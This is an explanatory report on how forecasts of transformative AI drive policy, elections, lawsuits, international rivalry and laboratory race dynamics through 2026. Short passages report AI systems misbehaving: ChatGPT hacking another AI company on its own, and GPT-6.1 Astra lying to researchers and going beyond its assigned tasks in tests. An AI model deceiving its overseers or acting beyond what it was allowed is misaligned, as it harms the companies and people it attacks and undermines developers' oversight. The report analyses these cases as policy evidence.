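If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they could not easily have reversed the decision. American doctors need about five years of training after medical school to become radiologists. Suppose a country that trains 1,000 a year stops for five years. If the forecast is wrong, it will have 5,000 too few. If it then trains 1,200 a year, the first of them will qualify five years later, and making up the shortage will take another 25 years. In the meantime, patients will wait longer to find out whether they have cancer.

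Continuing to train radiologists was also a risk. If Hinton had been right, the country would have had 5,000 specialists whose main skill had lost its value, although they would still have been doctors and could have retrained in another branch of medicine. A student who avoids radiology can choose another well-paid specialty, so the risk is mainly to the health service, if many students avoid radiology at once or a training program closes because of one forecast. Programs could prepare with far less risk by teaching trainees to work with AI and reviewing the number of places each year.

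## Voters and lawmakers

Only governments can change unemployment benefits or the safety rules for AI companies, and elected governments have more reason to prepare for job losses if voters ask them to. Political scientists have therefore tested whether people want different policies after hearing that machines may take jobs.

### Experiments on what voters want

In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang reported three experiments that made people more aware of the threat automation poses to jobs. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that this greater awareness did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people who blamed immigration and trade for job losses didn't change their views even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk.

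To test whether people ignore such warnings because the danger seems far off, Anil Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the warnings, taken together, made people more concerned about unemployment but did not change their support for a basic income, limits on automation or retraining. Earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more believable. There is still no mass unemployment, so those who doubted the 2026 date have been right so far.

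With roughly 610 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. If support were measured with a yes-or-no question, the difference between two groups would have to be almost 6 percentage points to be statistically significant.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It did find effects, most of them smaller than that. In late 2024, randomly chosen groups read a statement by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised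 this share by 6.7 points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

These changes did not lead to clear support for particular policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, including a basic income and higher unemployment benefits. They may also have raised support for education and for tighter control of big technology companies, but this is less certain. Raising the subject seems to have mattered about as much as the forecast itself. About 43% of participants said they would sign an online petition on the subject, but only about 3% did.

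A threat to someone's own job may affect their policy views more than a general forecast does. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of AI performing the workers' most frequent core task. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Because they showed what AI could already do, the experiment is weaker evidence of how people respond to predictions. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* found a similar pattern before the current AI boom. People concerned about technology wanted to slow it down but showed little extra demand for compensation. Other research, however, has found that telling workers the risk to their own occupation can change the taxes and government payments they prefer.

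In surveys, people who expect AI to replace workers tend to favor robot taxes and immigration limits, while people who expect it to help workers tend to favor retraining and social insurance, according to Northeastern University. But the first group leans conservative and the second leans liberal, so party politics may explain these preferences better than beliefs about AI do.

Fear may also discourage people from taking part in politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) reports experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace jobs, and others read that it would create them. Those who read about replacement trusted democracy less and were less willing to get involved in decisions about AI. Part of the difference could come from the text about job creation raising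 trust. If the effect is real, the workers who most need politicians to prepare for job losses may be especially unlikely to press them to do so.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their critics have been more active than most voters. Much of their money goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its rival Public First (not the polling firm of the same name) has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

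One aim of the industry's spending was to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, which covers the safety of advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

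After that race, the committees became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. However, Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so many of these Republicans might have lost without any voter backlash against AI money.

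Some of this spending is a response to expected AI, since the rules in dispute will govern models that don't exist yet. But AI companies already sell products subject to state laws, so they would have a reason to lobby even if they expected no further progress.

### Data centers, power bills and jobs

In the same election, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They supported restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some of its towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while others banned all of them. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) had found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center near them, including 48% who were strongly opposed.

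Voters who oppose data centers mostly give reasons other than transformative AI. Trapnell lists noise and the use of water, electricity and land. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democratic candidates in Texas attacked a tax break for data centers projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. In polls reported by Tom's Hardware (*Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*), beliefs about AI made very little difference to people's views of data centers.

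A town that rejects a proposed data center is acting on expectations about power bills and noise, not about what AI will be able to do in 2030. Voters are also reacting to companies' expectations of demand, because some of these data centers are being built for customers the companies only hope to have.

Fear of losing a job is more often a response to expected AI than to AI's present effects. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Yet job postings and layoffs in more exposed occupations showed no statistically significant response to AI. Experience with AI still contributes to the fear. Workers who used AI on the job put the chance at 25%, compared with 18% for those who didn't, and people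 who used it for more hours were more afraid.

Banning a local data center does almost nothing to reduce this danger, because a model running in Texas can do the work of an employee in Ohio. A ban does protect neighbors from noise, whether or not AI progresses as forecast. If enough towns ban data centers, AI development may also slow, but few voters seem to have had that in mind.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

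On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims when that report appeared.

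The complaint cites both cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out and company leaders' warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity. The attacks may be more useful in court. Under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and superintelligence has not yet caused any such loss. The nonprofits could argue that responding to the danger has cost them money.

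Using executives' warnings as evidence could also backfire. Companies that expect their statements to be used in court have a reason to warn the public less, and lawmakers need those warnings to prepare.

### Which preparations exist

Lawmakers have enacted few measures with transformative AI in mind. Congress has not regulated the technology. Swenson notes this may change now that Democrats have won control. California and New York have laws on the most advanced models, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks.

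The main American plans for dealing with large job losses are still proposals. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar want to tax the use of AI to pay for jobs programs, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own part of the AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) lists others, including a basic income and guaranteed jobs.

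| Measure | Status in the United States | If the forecast fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits that last longer when unemployment is high | Existing law | The extension costs almost nothing |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Law in California and New York | Some paperwork, but still useful for smaller accidents |
| Tax on AI use to fund jobs programs | Proposed | The programs can help other unemployed people, but the tax discourages useful AI |
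| Public stake in AI companies | Proposed | The stake may be worth little, and the loss depends on what the public paid |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | Proposed in various forms | It reduces poverty but costs about 10% of GDP every year |
| Halt to frontier AI development | Requested in court | People lose the benefits of better AI for as long as it lasts |

Unemployment benefits are the safest of these preparations because they respond to actual job losses instead of a forecast. But even extended benefits usually run out within a year, which is too soon for someone whose occupation has disappeared. They also require a work history, so they don't help beginners who can't find a first job because companies have frozen hiring.

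The effect of a basic income depends on who pays for it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that giving everyone the same amount doesn't narrow the gaps between their incomes. If one person earns $20,000 and another $100,000, a payment of $10,000 to each leaves them $80,000 apart. If a 10% tax on both incomes funds a payment of $6,000 to each, the gap falls to $72,000.

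The paper also suggests linking the payment to total output or capital. A payment set at a small share of output would stay affordable if AI fell short of expectations and grow if AI made the economy much richer. But it would be too small if AI took people's jobs before it raised output.

### Acting early or waiting

California wrote its frontier AI law, SB 53, before the capability it addresses existed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law is meant to prevent catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Large developers must publish their plans for managing such risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

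Less than a year later, in July 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own, Swenson reports. SB 53 may not require a company to report such an incident, because apart from some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, the reporting rule covers only incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The legislators foresaw that a model might get out of control but set a very high threshold for reporting it.

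People who would rather wait can cite this as an example of how hard it is to write rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet. When Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Rules based on a wrong guess can be hard to remove, because big companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

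The case for acting early is that amending a flawed law is easier than passing a new one. From 2027, California officials must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that SB 53 covers. Lawmakers could lower the reporting threshold with a short amendment, and the office that receives the reports already exists. Mistakes in a law also do less harm when it mainly requires disclosure than when it bans something.

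If Congress waits for unemployment to rise, it could act too late to help displaced office workers. Suppose it needs two years to pass and set up a program for them. A bill introduced in January 2027 would start to help people in 2029, but Lifland and colleagues think AI may be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Even if AI reaches that point ten years later than they think, workers would still go two years without the program if Congress started only after unemployment rose. The experiments suggest that Congress may well wait, because forecasts alone rarely lead voters to demand new programs.

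Workers and governments may also lose bargaining power. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, and a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies will find it harder to impose rules on them. This is an argument for giving the public a stake in AI companies early, since owners who promise to share their gains later may have little reason to keep the promise. The industry's campaign spending in 2026 had poor results, which suggests that voters still have considerable power.

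These arguments support measures that are easy to correct, such as incident reports or benefits that start automatically when unemployment rises, but they don't settle whether to halt frontier AI development. A halt could prevent a catastrophe that no later law can undo, but if the danger isn't real, some patients will die waiting for treatments that better AI would have found. The decision depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which a judge applying unfair competition law is poorly placed to estimate.

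## Rival states and competing AI laboratories

A government that halts AI development at home can't be sure that other countries will do the same, and a laboratory that slows down may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Governments and laboratories both act on what they expect rivals to gain. A state might attack a rival because it expects AI to make that rival unbeatable, and a laboratory might skip safety work because it expects most of the profits to go to whichever company builds transformative AI first.

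### Why a promise may not prevent a war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states can usually find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fight anyway. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, so that neither side knows what the other would accept. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't guarantee that it will keep the deal once it grows stronger.

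Suppose two states will divide a prize worth 100 next year. A war would settle the division for good, but each state would lose 10 by fighting. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. If they keep the peace, they avoid combined losses of 20 and split that amount equally, so each expects 50.

Now suppose one state may be close to an AI advance that would cut its rival's chance of winning a war to 10%. After the advance, war would be worth nothing to the rival (10 − 10), and its half of the gain from peace would leave it with only 10. Waiting is therefore worth 50 × (1 − p) + 10 × p, or 50 − 40p, where p is the probability of the advance. Striking now is worth 40, so the rival prefers to strike once it thinks the advance is more than 25% likely.

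Both states would be better off with a deal, even if the advance were certain. The stronger state could promise the weaker one 45 and keep 55, whereas each would get only 40 from war. But once the stronger state has its new AI, it can give the weaker one only 10, and the weaker state will have no better option than to accept. The weaker state foresees this and attacks. Because it acts on a forecast, the war can happen even if the AI would never have worked.

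The result depends on how much damage war would do. In this example, the weaker state strikes when p exceeds the damage to each side divided by 40. If that damage is 20, the threshold rises to 50%, and at 40 or more, no forecast justifies an attack. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), which builds on work by Fearon and Robert Powell, likewise finds that a declining power will refrain from attacking only if war would damage it enough. For the United States and China, the damage from a nuclear war would far outweigh almost any prize, which is a good reason to doubt that either would start one over AI. Leaders who thought that losing the AI race meant losing everything might judge differently.

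Secrecy makes the problem worse because a government can't see how good a rival's unreleased AI is, the way it can count missiles from space. It might put the chance of a decisive advance at 40% when the true figure is 5%. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to the years before a state builds superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem matters more.

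### Transfers and limits that the stronger state can't undo

A transfer can remove the motive for war if the stronger state makes it before the advance and can't take it back. Suppose the weaker state thinks the advance is 50% likely and values waiting at 30. A payment of 11 now raises that to 41, which is more than it expects from war. The stronger state expected 70 from peace and keeps 59, still more than the 40 it would get by fighting. Technical knowledge is hard to take back once shared, but it could help the recipient build dangerous AI.

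A limit on the AI itself would also work. If both states could verify that neither would train a system powerful enough to push the other's chance of winning below 40%, the weaker state would expect at least 40 later and would gain nothing by attacking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement of this kind, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using current AI. Much of the proposal concerns verification, because the members wouldn't trust one another.

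*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could reassure rivals without giving up powerful AI. It concludes that this would be very hard if rivals were confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. But rivals who are unsure may need only partial reassurance. Suppose a rival sees a 60% chance that the United States will gain such an advantage and a 50% chance that it would then abuse that advantage, for an overall risk of 30%. If inspections or legal limits lower the 50% to 30%, the overall risk falls to 18%, below the example's threshold of 25%.

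### Sabotage as a deterrent

States can also interfere with a rival's AI without going to war, for instance by hacking its data centers. A state that expects others to sabotage any attempt at dominance has less reason to make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that major powers may soon deter one another this way, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction. They compare it to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and write that they are describing a likely situation, not recommending attacks.

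Sabotage is tempting because the attacker loses little by it. If the weaker state in the example loses only 2 by launching a cyberattack that reliably prevents the advance, the attack is worthwhile once the advance is more than 5% likely. The threshold for war is much higher, so sabotage should be much more common than war. If the victim responds by slowing down, both states gain time, but if it retaliates, the sabotage may lead to war.

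*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent a race, since each side would slow the other's progress instead of speeding up its own. But it doubts that sabotage could stop AI progress permanently, and it warns of military escalation. If AI projects became well protected against hacking, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes, and that would be dangerously unstable.

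Researchers at the think tank RAND have also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack everyone can see, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's research succeeds. The two governments may disagree about when the research has become dangerous, and even the one doing it may not know. Deterrence by sabotage therefore seems more useful for slowing an obvious rush for dominance than for managing years of gradual progress.

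### Export controls and the talks of 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions have not given American companies a long lead, though the lead might have been shorter without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He supports three bills intended to restrain China further (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

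A longer lead would let American laboratories slow down without falling behind, but it could also make China more afraid of the future. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* distinguishes trade barriers from "hassling", which means harassing a rising power to slow it down. In its model, barriers shrink the prize without changing the balance of power. If the prize in the earlier example were 60 instead of 100, the weaker state would strike only above about 42%, because it would have less to lose by waiting. Chip controls are closer to hassling, since they are meant to affect who gets powerful AI, and from China's point of view they make an American advantage more likely.

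Talks between the US and Chinese governments have so far done little about the commitment problem. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. In November, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement that included this. An incident channel can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how powerful either side's AI becomes.

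An agreement may still be possible without much goodwill. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race or observe a moratorium, and assumes that a racing state has an 85% chance of developing AI safely. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0.7, two equally matched states that both pause can each expect 0.85. Racing alone might raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, but the risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff to about 0.80, so it keeps pausing. If the loser would get only 0.2, the expected payoff is 0.71 from racing alone and 0.60 from pausing, so the moratorium collapses. Self-interest therefore favors a moratorium when losing the race is bearable, which again depends on what the winner can credibly promise.

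### A model of laboratories that trade safety for speed

Competing laboratories face a similar choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level, here drawn at random between 0 and 1, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions take time, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility between teams. When e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster.

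Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the best is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only when s is above Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the probability falls to 60%.

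If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these average probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risk rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. Knowing more about rivals also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When teams can see that they are nearly level, each has to take fewer precautions than the others to win. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less to gain from cutting its precautions a little further, because it may already be far ahead or far behind.

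Openness about AI capabilities can prevent a war between states that would otherwise overestimate each other's progress, but it can also make laboratories more reckless. Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by checking a laboratory's precautions without publishing how advanced its models are.

### What later work changes

The model assumes that teams choose their precautions once, that only the winner matters, and that a disaster hurts everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead divides the race into many steps and has each team that ignores safety bear the risk alone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a two-player race where each player also bore their own risk. Unsafe moves were faster and paid more, but made a setback more likely for a player who won or tied. Players took more risks when they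 were behind. A laboratory that has just lost its lead may therefore need closer supervision than the leader.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by companies to give away part of any enormous profits. If this narrows the gap between winning and losing, teams have less reason to cut corners, much as when e falls from 1 to 0.5 in the table. But the winner, like the stronger state in Fearon's problem, would have little to stop it from breaking its promise.

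In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower pace makes each new model less dangerous. With three laboratories, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier. The main example covers the period from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses scientists in every field:

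| Who slows down | Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One laboratory | 0.06% at that laboratory, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

One laboratory's restraint achieves about 27% of what the common rule does, which would stretch the period from 18 months to 69. When every laboratory has to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, but speed is not limited, they race faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

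Gan's analysis also qualifies the finding that knowing a rival is ahead encourages a laboratory to cut corners. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories would publish late, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project and set the market's reward for speed so that laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capabilities. The model therefore can't show that competition makes real laboratories move fast. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 points instead of 69. The rule also leaves out what customers and patients lose by waiting for better AI, so 69 months is not the best pace for society. If safety researchers learned nothing during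 a delay, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

### How laboratories behaved in 2026

By July, many people inside the laboratories saw their situation much as these models describe it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible.

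In September, Amodei proposed such a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI's growing role in building new AI, and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Amodei's main fear was what a more capable swarm of agents could do in 6 to 12 months. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed with the proposal within a day, while the head of Nvidia had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

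On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan notes that it sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast laboratories develop AI. In the model, the accord leaves each laboratory with the same reason to race.

OpenAI's releases show both haste and restraint. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models within weeks, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. But in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet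 the Bar'*). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI had a selfish reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because a product that deceives its users hurts the company that sells it. A simple race model would predict that OpenAI would release it anyway, but race models are mainly about dangers that a laboratory imposes on everyone else. OpenAI was also responding to measured behavior, not to a forecast, and withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily stop a company from using it for research.

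Anthropic's delay in November is a clearer case of anticipation. In a follow-up essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones.

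Purchases of computing power are harder to interpret. In an interview titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei predicted "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, and the interviewer asked why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power. A laboratory that was certain of that forecast and indifferent to risk would buy all it could. But if it did and customers came later than expected, it could go bankrupt, so moderate purchases are compatible with a sincere but uncertain forecast.

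*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. Anthropic has moved partly toward openness by promising outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check its safety practices and report incidents, which is close to the kind of inspection that doesn't publicize how far ahead a laboratory is.

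### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median delays:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
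| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants by law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since releasing a product six weeks late can be costly for Anthropic even if it hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives.

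Waiting periods cause more delay because they apply to every new model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that six more generations of models will be needed once AI is improving itself. If research stopped completely during each 14-day wait, that would add 84 days. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the delay would be shorter. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This estimate uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's figures.

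In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of the measures would add nearly that much time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

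Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The disagreement is partly about whether an American pause would persuade China to negotiate or let it catch up. The commitment problem gives some support to both sides. A visible pause is better evidence of restraint than a promise, but a pause that the United States could end in a day would reassure China less than a limit that inspectors could verify.

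### Whether laboratories profit from their own forecasts

Critics accuse laboratories of exaggerating AI's power in order to attract money and staff, or its dangers in order to get rules that hurt competitors. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* calls this a familiar response to Amodei's essays and rejects it. Amodei acknowledges the accusations of hype and regulatory capture (bending regulation to suit the companies it covers). He replies that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed and profit, and has at times given up revenue or part of its lead.

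Some evidence supports the charge. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of its responsible practices, so a reputation for taking the danger seriously is commercially valuable. The chip bills he supports would hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic for customers. Slowing down also did not obviously upset investors. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, although they had been volatile and other news may have contributed.

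In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Borup, Brown and colleagues argue that expectations about a technology draw in investors and researchers and give them roles to play, which can help produce the technology. A founder who sincerely believes a forecast will still repeat it most often to people who might fund the technology, so benefiting from a forecast does not prove that the speaker is dishonest.

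Self-interest does not prove that the forecast is wrong either. Todd found that company heads have recently been only somewhat too optimistic about AI progress, while superforecasters and the public underestimated it. Opponents of a slowdown can have interests too, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. The employees' statement is also hard to explain as a plan to harm competitors, because people at rival companies signed it together.

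Anthropic's interests are a reason to doubt its claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz points out that Amodei has to believe this to justify building the technology while warning about it. If the claim is false, Anthropic should stop, and Amodei writes that it would. Outside evaluators could help test the claim if they can publish what they find and the company can't dismiss them for it.
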